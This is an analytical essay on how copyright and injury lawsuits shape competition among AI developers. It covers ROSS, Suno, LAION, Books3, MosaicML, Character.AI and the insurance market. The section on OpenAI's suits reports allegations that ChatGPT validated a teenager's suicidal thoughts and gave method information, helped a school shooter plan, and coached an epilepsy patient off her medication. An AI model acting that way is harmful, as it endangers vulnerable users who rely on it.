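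In January 2021, days before its service ended, ROSS filed an antitrust counterclaim. It accused Westlaw of using exclusionary tactics to "deter investment and entry", according to a post by ROSS's lawyers, Crowell & Moring. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Asks Court to Dismiss ROSS's Monopoly Claim* (2021), Thomson Reuters answered that it had lawfully refused to do business with a competitor.

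Judge Stark found too little evidence for ROSS's claim that the copyright suit was "sham litigation" and dismissed it, according to National Magazine's *Separate markets in legal information*. He let ROSS proceed with its claim that Thomson Reuters illegally tied its database of court opinions to its search tools by selling them only as a package. Judge Bibas dismissed that claim in September 2024 because ROSS had not supported it with evidence, according to LawNext's *Federal Court Dismisses ROSS Intelligence's Remaining Antitrust Claim Against Thomson Reuters* (2024). In 2025 he rejected ROSS's defence that Thomson Reuters had misused its copyrights to stifle competition.

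ROSS's antitrust counterclaim failed after more than three and a half years. This suggests that antitrust law, the remedy the US Copyright Office prefers for such conduct, works too slowly to save a start-up. ROSS's loss doesn't settle the economic question, because even a well-founded copyright suit can remove a competitor.

Removing ROSS may not have protected Westlaw for long. Six developers of legal research tools, including Paxton AI and the non-profit Free Law Project, supported ROSS's appeal in a brief by Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein (2025), *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms*. They say that a handful of companies long dominated the market and that newer tools have begun to change this. They quote Thomson Reuters' chief executive as telling analysts that the company was seeing "a new era of competition" and mentioning "a bunch of startups".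 So other small companies entered the same market while the suit that closed ROSS was still in court.

The same brief warns that many legal technology developers are small and have limited ability to defend infringement suits, "however meritless". These companies compete with Thomson Reuters and wanted ROSS to win, so they had reason to stress the danger. Their existence is better evidence than their warning because it shows that some founders and investors went ahead despite what had happened to ROSS, though the brief can't show how many decided not to.

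### Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio produce complete songs from short written descriptions. Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the following month. Neither the labels nor the start-ups published what the start-ups paid.

The settlements changed both companies' products. Udio stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to build a licensed service with Universal. Suno agreed to replace its models with ones trained on licensed music and to restrict downloads, especially for people who don't pay. Suno gave up some of what attracted users, but it had just raised $250 million from investors at a $2.45 billion valuation while all three labels were still suing it.

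Suno's fundraising shows that a lawsuit with enormous potential damages doesn't always scare off investors. In the formula above, V matters as well as p. If investors think their $250 million could become $2.5 billion, they can accept an 80% chance of losing everything and expect to double their money on average. ROSS sold research tools to lawyers, and few investors would have expected a tenfold return from it in the middle of a lawsuit. Exposure is therefore most dangerous to small companies with modest prospects, and most small companies are in that group.

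The plaintiffs also wanted different things. Record labels make money by licensing music, so they can earn more if Suno stays in business. Thomson Reuters had already refused to license its headnotes to ROSS. With only a few companies to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference in outcomes came from the plaintiffs and how much from the boom in AI investment between 2020 and 2025.

After settling with Warner, Suno presented its v6 model as made in partnership with the music industry, but it still had no deal with Universal or Sony, according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*. The two labels filed another suit on 18 September 2026. They claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*.

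The new suit covers 60,202 recordings, which the judge had told the labels to put in a parallel case instead of adding to the first (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). If a court counted each recording as a separate work, damages would be $45 million at the ordinary statutory minimum, about a fifth of the money Suno raised in 2025. They would be $181 million at Anthropic's settlement rate of about $3,000 a work, and $9 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement, well over three times Suno's 2025 valuation. Suno has asked the judge to pause this suit until key rulings in the first (Muyskens, *AI Music Startup Wants Labels' Second IP Suit Paused*, 2026).

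Several other plaintiffs are also suing:

- The owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights filed separate suits in California in November 2026 and want hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages, according to Atkins (2026), in *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.
- Musicians have proposed a class action over the copying of their identifying attributes. Suno replies that copyright does not protect a musician's style, as Adlin (2026), in *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles*, reports.
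- In Germany, Suno disagrees with a Munich court's ruling in its dispute with GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters. Schwarzkopp describes an appeal as one of its options.

Suno has settled with one large copyright owner at a time, whereas Anthropic settled with a whole class of owners at once. Suno's settlement with Warner does not bind owners of other songs, so a start-up that settles this way may have to keep finding money for further claims.

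### Survival or consolidation

After a settlement like this, the start-up keeps its name and staff but depends on its former opponent for the right to train. Whether that counts as survival depends on how much it needs the deal. Warner's licence would be only a convenience for Suno if it could train a competitive model on music from independent artists. But if its users expect a model trained on the major labels' catalogues, the labels can raise their price or add restrictions at each renewal. Customers might then choose among several AI music services that all pay the same three labels.

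Suno and Udio probably survived as companies, while the labels gained influence over the market they compete in. This is a kind of consolidation, though it favours record labels and does not directly strengthen OpenAI or Google. It could still make entry harder, because anyone starting a music generator now will face labels with paying customers and a record of suing. But a newcomer could also use the existing licences as a template and might get a cheaper deal than Suno did. Since the labels and the start-ups have kept their terms private, outsiders can't tell which outcome is more likely.

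Performers may not receive much of the labels' gain. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

ROSS would probably have preferred Suno's position, since it asked for a licence before it copied anything. If it had been able to pay Thomson Reuters for the headnotes, it might still be offering lawyers an alternative to Westlaw. A company that depends on a licence adds less competition than an independent one, but more than one that has closed.

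This kind of dependence should not arise in injury suits, where the plaintiff has nothing to license and a settlement ends the relationship. ROSS's trouble raising money could much more easily recur in these suits, since investors would also struggle to estimate an injury award, and a plaintiff who wants the product withdrawn may not accept any amount of money to drop the case.

### Whom plaintiffs sue

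ROSS, Suno and Udio are well known because their cases were dramatic, so they may not be typical. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) covers 559 written opinions by US federal judges in disputes about AI, from 2006 to April 2026. GPT-5 sorted most of the opinions into categories, and the research team checked a sample by hand.

Companies were the defendants in 77% of opinions and individuals in 13%, excluding opinions about the use of AI in court itself, such as lawyers filing documents that a chatbot wrote. Individuals were the plaintiffs in 44% and companies in 40%. Because the company category includes Meta as well as the smallest start-ups, these figures don't show whether small developers face more or fewer suits than their size would suggest.

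Of the 135 opinions on intellectual property, 57 (42%) involved one owner of an AI system suing another, and 39 involved an AI owner suing someone who used AI. Only 29 (21%) involved people such as songwriters suing the owner of an AI system that had used their work or data. The opinions cover patents, trade secrets and trademarks as well as copyright, so most of them are not about training data. But they suggest that disputes between businesses are common in AI, and that rich developers are not the only ones who need to worry about lawsuits.

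A better test would count copyright defendants by their revenue or staff when they were sued. Lists of famous cases can't replace that count, because reporters pay more attention to OpenAI and Meta than to a company with six employees. Written opinions also leave out many suits, so a start-up that settles or closes before a judge writes one won't appear in Yu and Hutson's data. ROSS, one of their examples, does appear, but its case produced so many rulings only because its insurance paid for lawyers after the business had closed.

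### Companies that leave no docket

A docket, the court's list of filings in a case, covers only companies that were sued. It doesn't show a founder who chose another business after reading about ROSS, a start-up that dropped a product after a threatening letter, or an owner who quietly sold to a bigger company because it could bear the legal risk.

Suppose 100 people plan to start AI companies in a field where copyright owners often sue. Because of the risk, 30 give up the idea and 10 sell early to a large developer. The other 60 stay independent, and plaintiffs sue six of them, of which two close. A researcher with complete court records would find six suits and two closures, although competition would have lost 42 of the 100 potential independent companies.

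Counting court cases would understate the harm lawsuits do to newcomers because of the missing companies, but adding up founders' stories would exaggerate it. Most start-ups fail or sell for reasons unrelated to copyright. Some of the 30 founders would have run out of money anyway, and some of the 10 owners would have sold to anyone who offered a good price. Founders whose companies have failed may also prefer to blame a lawsuit rather than a weak product.

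Researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar start-ups with different legal exposure. For example, they could compare investment in new music generators before and after the labels sued in June 2024 with investment in generators of something no large owner controls, such as computer code or synthetic speech. A fall in music investment relative to the others would suggest that the suits kept companies out. The researchers should count the companies that raised money as well as the dollars, because one large deal, such as Suno's $250 million, can hide the disappearance of many small ones.

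## What lawsuits do to open developers

ROSS and Suno had products to sell and investors who might pay for a defence, but many open developers have neither. They may be university groups, non-profit associations or a few volunteers, and even a company that publishes a model may earn nothing directly from it. Publishing a model also changes a developer's legal position, whatever the developer's size.

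### What publication changes

A developer that publishes its training data, or names it, tells copyright owners what it copied. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources. Novelists relied on that paper when they sued Meta that July. If a developer keeps its sources secret, owners who suspect copying must guess from what its model writes, or sue and hope that a judge orders disclosure.

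Publishing a dataset can also be a separate infringement, because US law gives copyright owners control over distribution as well as copying. Each company that downloads the dataset then makes its own copies and risks its own damages award, so one free dataset can lead to repeated awards over the same works.

Developers also can't recall a model once they have published it. Suno settled with Warner partly by agreeing to replace its models and restrict downloads. A developer whose model is already on thousands of other people's computers can't offer that. It can stop distributing the model, but it can't add a filter to copies it no longer controls.

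US courts must waive statutory damages for a non-profit educational institution, library or archive that copied works while reasonably believing this was fair use. This would help many university groups, but not volunteer collectives or start-ups. The rule covers reproducing works and does not mention distributing them.

### Books3 and the Pile

In 2020, the independent developer Shawn Presser released Books3, the text of about 196,000 books from a shadow library, to give small developers the kind of data that OpenAI had. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included it in the Pile, a free dataset of roughly 800 gigabytes from 22 sources. The Pile became a standard starting point for people training open models.

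In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the website that hosted the Books3 dataset to take it down. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, also withdrew access. Companies that had already trained models on Books3 kept them, as Meta did with Llama, but a law-abiding newcomer in 2024 had to find its books elsewhere.

This is a small example of entrenchment, and it happened without a court judgment. Judge Alsup's ruling allows developers to buy and scan books, but doing this for that many books would cost a few million dollars, which Meta could easily afford and most volunteers could not.

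If every book in Books3 qualified for statutory damages, each company that copied the dataset could owe $147 million at the ordinary minimum, or $588 million at the rate Anthropic paid. Not every book would qualify, but even a tenth of the lower sum would bankrupt a group like EleutherAI. That may be why copyright owners have focused on companies that used the dataset.

### LAION and the German research exception

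LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion pictures paired with descriptions. The dataset contains only links to the pictures, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* explains, but LAION had to download them to check that the descriptions matched. One of them belonged to the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued. LAION has so far won the case.

German law has two relevant exceptions for text and data mining, both based on an EU directive. Section 44b of the Copyright Act lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, including for profit, unless the owner has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Section 60d covers scientific research by non-commercial bodies, and owners can neither opt out of it nor demand payment.

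The District Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024, relying only on the research exception. The Higher Regional Court upheld the result on 10 December 2025 and went "significantly further", according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, finding that both exceptions applied. photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) reports that the court accepted the rights reservation by Kneschke's picture agency as valid but did not consider it machine-readable. The judges left open what an opt-out must look like today, so a commercial developer collecting pictures now can't safely assume that it may ignore a ban written in ordinary words.

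The research exception gives a non-profit much firmer protection. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* calls it "broad and unrestricted". AG Bildkunst, which represents visual artists, objects that the Hamburg judgment amounts to instructions for getting round copyright, because commercial companies can use what the non-profit collects. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney drew on LAION's data.

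AG Bildkunst has a point, since a rich company could pay a non-profit to collect data for it. But LAION's users receive links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures must download them itself and find its own legal basis for doing so. Free data also helps a start-up more than it helps Google, which has already indexed much of the web.

The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which must decide whether copying a photograph to create a training dataset infringes copyright, according to the court's press release in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The judges heard the case on 3 September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If they uphold the judgment only on the research exception, non-profits will be safe, but commercial open developers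 will learn little.

LAION may have survived as much because of German damages law as because of the research exception. Germany has no statutory damages, so a dispute over one photograph involves only a modest sum. In the United States, if American owners had registered one in 10,000 of the pictures in time, the ordinary minimum in statutory damages would come to about $439 million. A non-profit facing that claim might have had to give up before any judge considered whether its work was research.

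### The suit over MosaicML's models

MosaicML, a start-up founded in 2020, sold tools for training AI models. In May and June 2023 it released the MPT models, which it promoted as open-source and free for commercial use. Databricks, a much larger software company, bought it the same year. Novelists including Rebecca Makkai and Jason Reynolds sued both companies in 2024.

Databricks and MosaicML don't dispute much of the copying. In their *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), they admit that MosaicML downloaded Books3 and a similar collection from RedPajama, a dataset released by Together AI. MosaicML trained three MPT models on the RedPajama books, then refined one of them, StoryWriter, on fiction from Books3. The companies say all of this was fair use.

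They also admit that Databricks took on MosaicML's liabilities along with its assets. A small open developer may escape suits while it is poor, but the claims against it remain and become worth pursuing once a rich company buys it. A careful buyer will lower its offer to account for them or choose a different start-up. Being judgment-proof is therefore less useful to founders who hope to sell their company than to volunteers.

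The case shows how differently a suit proceeds when the developer has kept its data secret. MosaicML had publicly described the data behind MPT, but Databricks admits that it has never publicly identified the training data for DBRX, a later model it announced in March 2024. Judge Charles Breyer at one point dismissed the suit but let the authors file a new complaint with evidence they had obtained from the companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

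Databricks replied that the new complaint accused it only of copying books in DBRX's early development, not of training the finished model on them. According to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Breyer refused in April 2026 to dismiss the case on that ground. A developer may therefore have to defend experiments that never reached the public. The same blog reports that the authors won permission to question 15 witnesses under oath instead of the usual ten. Databricks can afford lawyers for that many sessions, but few university groups could.

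In June the authors asked Breyer to rule for them without a trial, calling the copying "undoubtedly substitutive" (Weld, *Authors Ask Calif. Court For Win In AI Training Copyright Case*, 2026). The companies have asked for the opposite ruling. Breyer will hear both sides on 18 December 2026 and has set no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

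### What the briefs say about open datasets

The brief that EFF filed with the Chamber of Progress in this case makes the strongest argument that a loss for Databricks would hurt open developers. According to the brief, the authors suing Databricks want a "data provenance" rule, under which a fair use defense would fail unless the developer had licensed or lawfully acquired every copy in its dataset. Volunteers and researchers built the main open datasets by scraping the web, so some infringing material inevitably got in. Under the rule, everyone who used the data would be at risk, even if they had no part in collecting it.

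Many developers would be affected if they had to clear the rights to Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages that contains more than 9.5 petabytes of data. EFF cites a Mozilla study that found at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 used the archive. According to the study, the archive has improved competition and openness about how developers build models. Developers would have to trace the owners of pages that other people scraped more than a decade ago, and remove works whose owners can't be found.

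Breyer could rule for the authors on the narrow ground that developers may not knowingly download a pirated library. That rule would apply to MosaicML's use of Books3, which consists of pirated books. It would not apply to most uses of Common Crawl, which consists mostly of pages that people put online for anyone to read, with some pirated material mixed in. EFF's prediction depends on a court requiring that no item in a dataset was ever pirated, and Alsup's ruling against Anthropic's pirated library didn't require that.

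Another brief for the companies, *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), argues that copyright owners have always overestimated the damage from new technology. Film studios fought the video recorder, and home video became one of their most profitable businesses. But the studios made that money by selling and renting out their own films on tape. Novelists have no equivalent product to sell to users of a language model unless they can license their books for training, and Databricks says it doesn't need a license.

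### Whether a model is itself a copy

*Andersen v. Stability AI* may be the suit with the most at stake for people who publish model weights. Stability AI helped create Stable Diffusion and released its weights in 2022. The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued in January 2023, and in August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed them to pursue the claim that the model itself contains their work. The case has moved slowly. When the authors and Databricks filed their motions in the summer of 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted four other AI copyright cases that had reached that stage, and *Andersen* was not among them.

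If the artists are right, Stability distributed copies of their pictures every time somebody downloaded the model, and so did the websites that hosted it and the hobbyists who shared modified versions. OpenAI and Anthropic would largely avoid this kind of claim because they keep their main models on servers they control. This is the clearest example of a legal theory that would burden open developers more than closed ones of the same size.

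European courts disagree about whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty's photographs. In the same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised.

Published weights let either side in a lawsuit test how much a model has memorised without asking the developer. This helps a developer whose model has memorised very little, though the evidence may differ from model to model. When authors sued Meta over Llama, they argued that it could reproduce passages from their books and that Meta had deprived them of licensing income. Judge Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*.

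### Training only on text that nobody will sue over

An open developer can avoid most of this by using only works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. The largest well-documented attempt is the Common Pile, published in June 2025. It holds eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents, old books and computer code.

The researchers used it to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They trained one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They reported that, despite the clean data, both performed about as well as the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of text.

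But Meta had released those Llama models in 2023, about two years before the clean models arrived. The Comma models also did worse on tests of everyday common sense. The researchers thought this might be because the dataset had little text from sources such as personal blogs and hobby sites, whose authors rarely think to attach an open licence.

Quantity is a bigger obstacle. At roughly four bytes per token, eight terabytes is about two trillion tokens, or an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3. A developer can train on the same data repeatedly, but with diminishing returns. Open licences therefore let small developers build small models safely, but so far not models that approach the frontier.

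Many open licences require credit to the author, and it is unsettled whether a developer can meet this requirement by publishing a list of a model's sources. Training on openly licensed text therefore still carries some legal risk, though much less than training on Books3.

A middle course is to train on the open web but leave out sites that object. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, removed pages from websites that had blocked AI crawlers, including pages collected before the block. Apertus was still trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so this approach gives up far less data than using only openly licensed text. It suits European law, but in the United States it would be no defence if courts decided that training needs permission.

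### Whether exposure has made developers more secretive

Developers tell the public less about their training data than they used to. Meta named its sources for Llama 1 in detail. Its Llama 2 paper, published in July 2023, less than two weeks after the novelists sued, described the data only as coming from publicly available sources. Databricks was similarly vague about DBRX after MosaicML had been open about MPT.

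Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes the researchers made to the questions and the list of companies between the two editions. The index also covers much more than training data.

It is hard to show that lawsuits made AI developers more secretive. In March 2023, before any author had sued it over ChatGPT, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. Those reasons don't rule out fear of lawsuits, since a company would have little reason to admit that fear when a plaintiff could quote the admission as evidence of wilful infringement. But OpenAI also withheld the model's size and the computing power it used, which are of no interest to copyright owners, so competition must explain at least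 that part of its secrecy.

The timing of Llama 2 is also weak evidence that the suit made Meta disclose less, since a company does not usually write a long technical paper in eleven days. Meta's lawyers could have foreseen the suit, or Meta could have followed OpenAI's example. Researchers could test whether legal exposure reduces disclosure by tracking what the same companies disclose about data and about hardware. If disclosure about data fell much further, legal exposure would be the most likely reason.

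Developers clearly have an incentive to disclose less about their training data, because plaintiffs have used what developers disclosed about Llama 1 and MPT. Some developers have accepted the risk. The Allen Institute for AI, a well-funded non-profit in Seattle, still publishes the full training data for its OLMo models. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Honest developers are at less of a disadvantage when their competitors must disclose too, but a summary is much less useful to researchers than the data.

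### Open does not mean small

Most of the strongest open models come from large companies, including Meta and several Chinese developers such as Alibaba. People who argue that lawsuits crush open developers often have smaller groups like EleutherAI in mind. The large companies have other sources of income and can pay for lawyers, or in the Chinese case may be hard for American plaintiffs to reach, so a suit that would end a volunteer project would barely affect them.

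Almost all companies that release open models publish the weights and keep the training data to themselves. Start-ups can build products on these models, so lawsuits could shut down every volunteer group and start-ups would still have enough models to use. But the open data would disappear. Newcomers need that data to train their own models, and researchers need it to check what a model learned from.

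## Suits over harm to users, and who bears their cost

People who go to court to make AI safer are more likely to sue over a death or an injury than over copied books or songs. A developer that trained only on public domain text is as open to a suit over death or injury as one that trained on Books3.

### Paying per user instead of per book

Injury damages grow with the number of people using a product, not the number of works its developer copied, so they affect a small company differently than copyright damages do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two chatbot companies each earn $20 a year per user, their products seriously injure one user in a million each year, and each injury costs $5 million in damages. The last row adds the copyright damages from the earlier example, the statutory minimum for 482,000 pirated books.

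| | 100,000 users | 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Expected injuries a year | 0.1 | 500 |
| Expected injury damages a year | $500,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Injury damages as a share of revenue | 25% | 25% |
| Copyright bill for the same books | 181 years of revenue | 13 days of revenue |

On average, the injury suits cost both companies the same share of revenue, so they don't entrench the large one.

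However, the small company never pays the average, because it pays nothing in about nine years out of ten and then one claim costs it two and a half years of revenue. The large company can budget $2.5 billion and will rarely be off by more than a tenth, unless one faulty model hurts many people at once.

Defence costs are also harder on small companies, because a developer facing a dozen similar suits can reuse most of its documents and expert witnesses. So injury suits should still burden small companies somewhat more than large ones, though far less than copyright suits do.

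### Character.AI and its larger partner

The first prominent injury suit over a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after growing attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He had used Character.AI, the company's app for talking to invented characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they and dozens of colleagues went back to Google in 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal, weeks before Garcia sued.

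Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Families argued that Google had taken a substantial part in developing the technology. Google said that Character.AI was a separate company and that it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims against Google go forward. She also accepted that a chatbot app can count as a product, which makes product liability claims possible.

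In January 2026 the start-up, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money comes from Google. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when its settlements with the five families were still preliminary. It blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The computing and talent costs would probably have bankrupted it even without the legal expenses. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying 404 Media's account of the chief executive's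 declaration, gives computing costs of $56.1 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

The suits may still have prevented a rescue of the company. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* reports that its investment banker approached 28 possible partners or buyers, who liked the product and the user base but saw the litigation and regulatory trouble as a serious obstacle. The banker worked for the company and needed to justify a low price, but 28 approaches are still better evidence than the ROSS founders' word that investors had turned them down.

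Disney hired 66 of the 86 employees, including the former chief executive, and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Disney offered the company $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, won the app and the business at the December auction with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The sales still needed a judge's approval, and the hearing was set for 7 December.

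The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash for more than 200 listed creditors and anyone who wins damages. That equals about five months of the company's losses. Most of the value had already gone to Google in 2024 and to the staff whom Disney hired in 2026. An AI start-up's main asset is often its people, and they can leave before a court awards damages. Lawyers for the states argued that the hiring had also hurt other bidders.

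A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets free of old claims, and the company requests those terms in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). According to National Law Review, the buyer remains responsible for what it does afterwards, and state governments can generally still seek orders against harmful conduct even when they can't collect money. Kentucky and Pennsylvania are suing. The product may therefore survive under an owner that doesn't owe the families anything, although Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

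Suing Google gave the families a defendant that could pay even if the start-up failed. It also gave every large company a reason to examine a start-up's safety before paying for its technology. That may make risky start-ups more careful, or it may lead large companies to avoid licensing deals and build the products themselves, which would leave fewer independent developers. There has been only one settlement, and its terms are secret, so nobody can say which response is more common. Disney asked the bankruptcy court for releases from liability, which the judge did not approve but may consider later.

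### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the newer injury suits target OpenAI, the market leader. Matt and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They say ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

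*Raine v. OpenAI* is now one of a group of cases before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In February 2026, a California court ordered the first 12 coordinated. The motion that led to the order lists eight of them, including five wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August, Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, is also a defendant.

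The number of suits is growing quickly. In early September, survivors of a school shooting in Canada filed 30 more, saying that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*). Eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in a single week of October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Google now faces a suit over its chatbot, Gemini, from the family of a 13-year-old girl (Common Dreams, 2026, *'Should Terrify All of Us'*).

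The burden of suits over harm to users falls on the leading AI developers. This may be because injuries rise with the number of users, or because plaintiffs' lawyers pursue the companies with the most money. The copyright litigation that closed ROSS, by contrast, burdened a startup.

In a wrongful death suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, say that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a limit no user can override, while the rule on medical advice carries less authority. They want a jury to conclude that OpenAI could have protected her but chose to protect itself from copyright owners. Another possible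 explanation is that copied text is easier to recognise than dangerous advice, and that many people want medical answers. OpenAI says she used a model it has since withdrawn.

### The judgment-proof problem

A small developer may escape the cost of injury suits altogether. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care and engage in risky activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost.

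Suppose a product has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, and safeguards costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 2%. The safeguards would prevent $8 million in expected harm a year, four times their cost. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, a company with $10 billion will buy them because it expects to save that $8 million. A company with $5 million can't lose more than that. The safeguards would reduce its expected losses by only $400,000 a year (8% of $5 million), so it won't buy them.

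More generally, under strict liability, a company whose assets don't exceed the full harm buys the safeguards only if 8% of its assets is more than $2 million, so it must have more than $25 million. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing, so it compares the $2 million with 10% of its assets, and the threshold falls to $20 million. Negligence can therefore lead somewhat poorer companies to buy the safeguards than strict liability can. The Raines rely on both strict product liability and negligence.

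The careless company also has lower costs. The large company pays $2 million for safeguards and expects to pay $2 million in damages, $4 million in all. The start-up spends nothing on safeguards and expects to lose $500,000. If the product would earn $3 million a year before these costs, the large company stays out of the market and the start-up enters, even though the expected harm is $10 million a year.

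Suits may ease worries about entrenchment by leaving room for small companies, but those companies are the ones that skimp on safety. A small company that buys the safeguards anyway has to compete with them. Suits brought to make AI safer could therefore push risky products towards the companies with the least to lose.

Several things weaken this effect. Founders care about their reputations and may be sued in person, as Shazeer and De Freitas were. A start-up that hopes to be worth billions could lose that future value as well as its cash. A rich partner that may have to pay damages has the same reason as a large company to insist on safeguards. The problem is worst for a company with little money, modest ambitions and no backer, perhaps one that builds a companion app on somebody else's open model. Using a free model spares it the cost of training, so it can reach many users with almost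 no assets.

The largest developers have the same problem with larger harms. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a great many wrongful death suits, but not for a disaster that did a trillion dollars of damage. Every AI developer is at least partly judgment-proof for harms that large, so liability alone gives even the largest ones too little reason to be careful.

### What insurers have done

Insurance could solve the small company's problem in the first example by turning a rare $5 million claim into a yearly premium. If insurers add 40% to the expected cost for their expenses and profit, the company with 100,000 users pays $700,000 a year, or 35% of its revenue, while the large company can cover its own claims for an expected 25%. This puts the small company at a disadvantage, but investors can plan for a yearly premium.

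Insurance cover for AI has become harder to get. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. One of Berkley's proposed clauses would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for much of the industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which small businesses would normally rely on if somebody claimed their product had injured them.

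Even without such clauses, an insurer may refuse to pay. Meta's insurers asked a Delaware court to rule that their policies don't cover suits over harm to young social media users, and the dispute was still open in December 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). The firm expects more disputes of this kind. Meta can pay its own lawyers during such a dispute, but a start-up like ROSS, whose insurer paid for its defence, could not.

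Other insurers have started to price the risk. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, combines insurance with an audit against its own safety standard. A policy that includes an audit could help small developers prove to customers that they are careful.

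The insurance available to the largest developers is small compared with the claims they could face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though another of the paper's sources put the figure much lower. The paper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims, which few start-ups could do.

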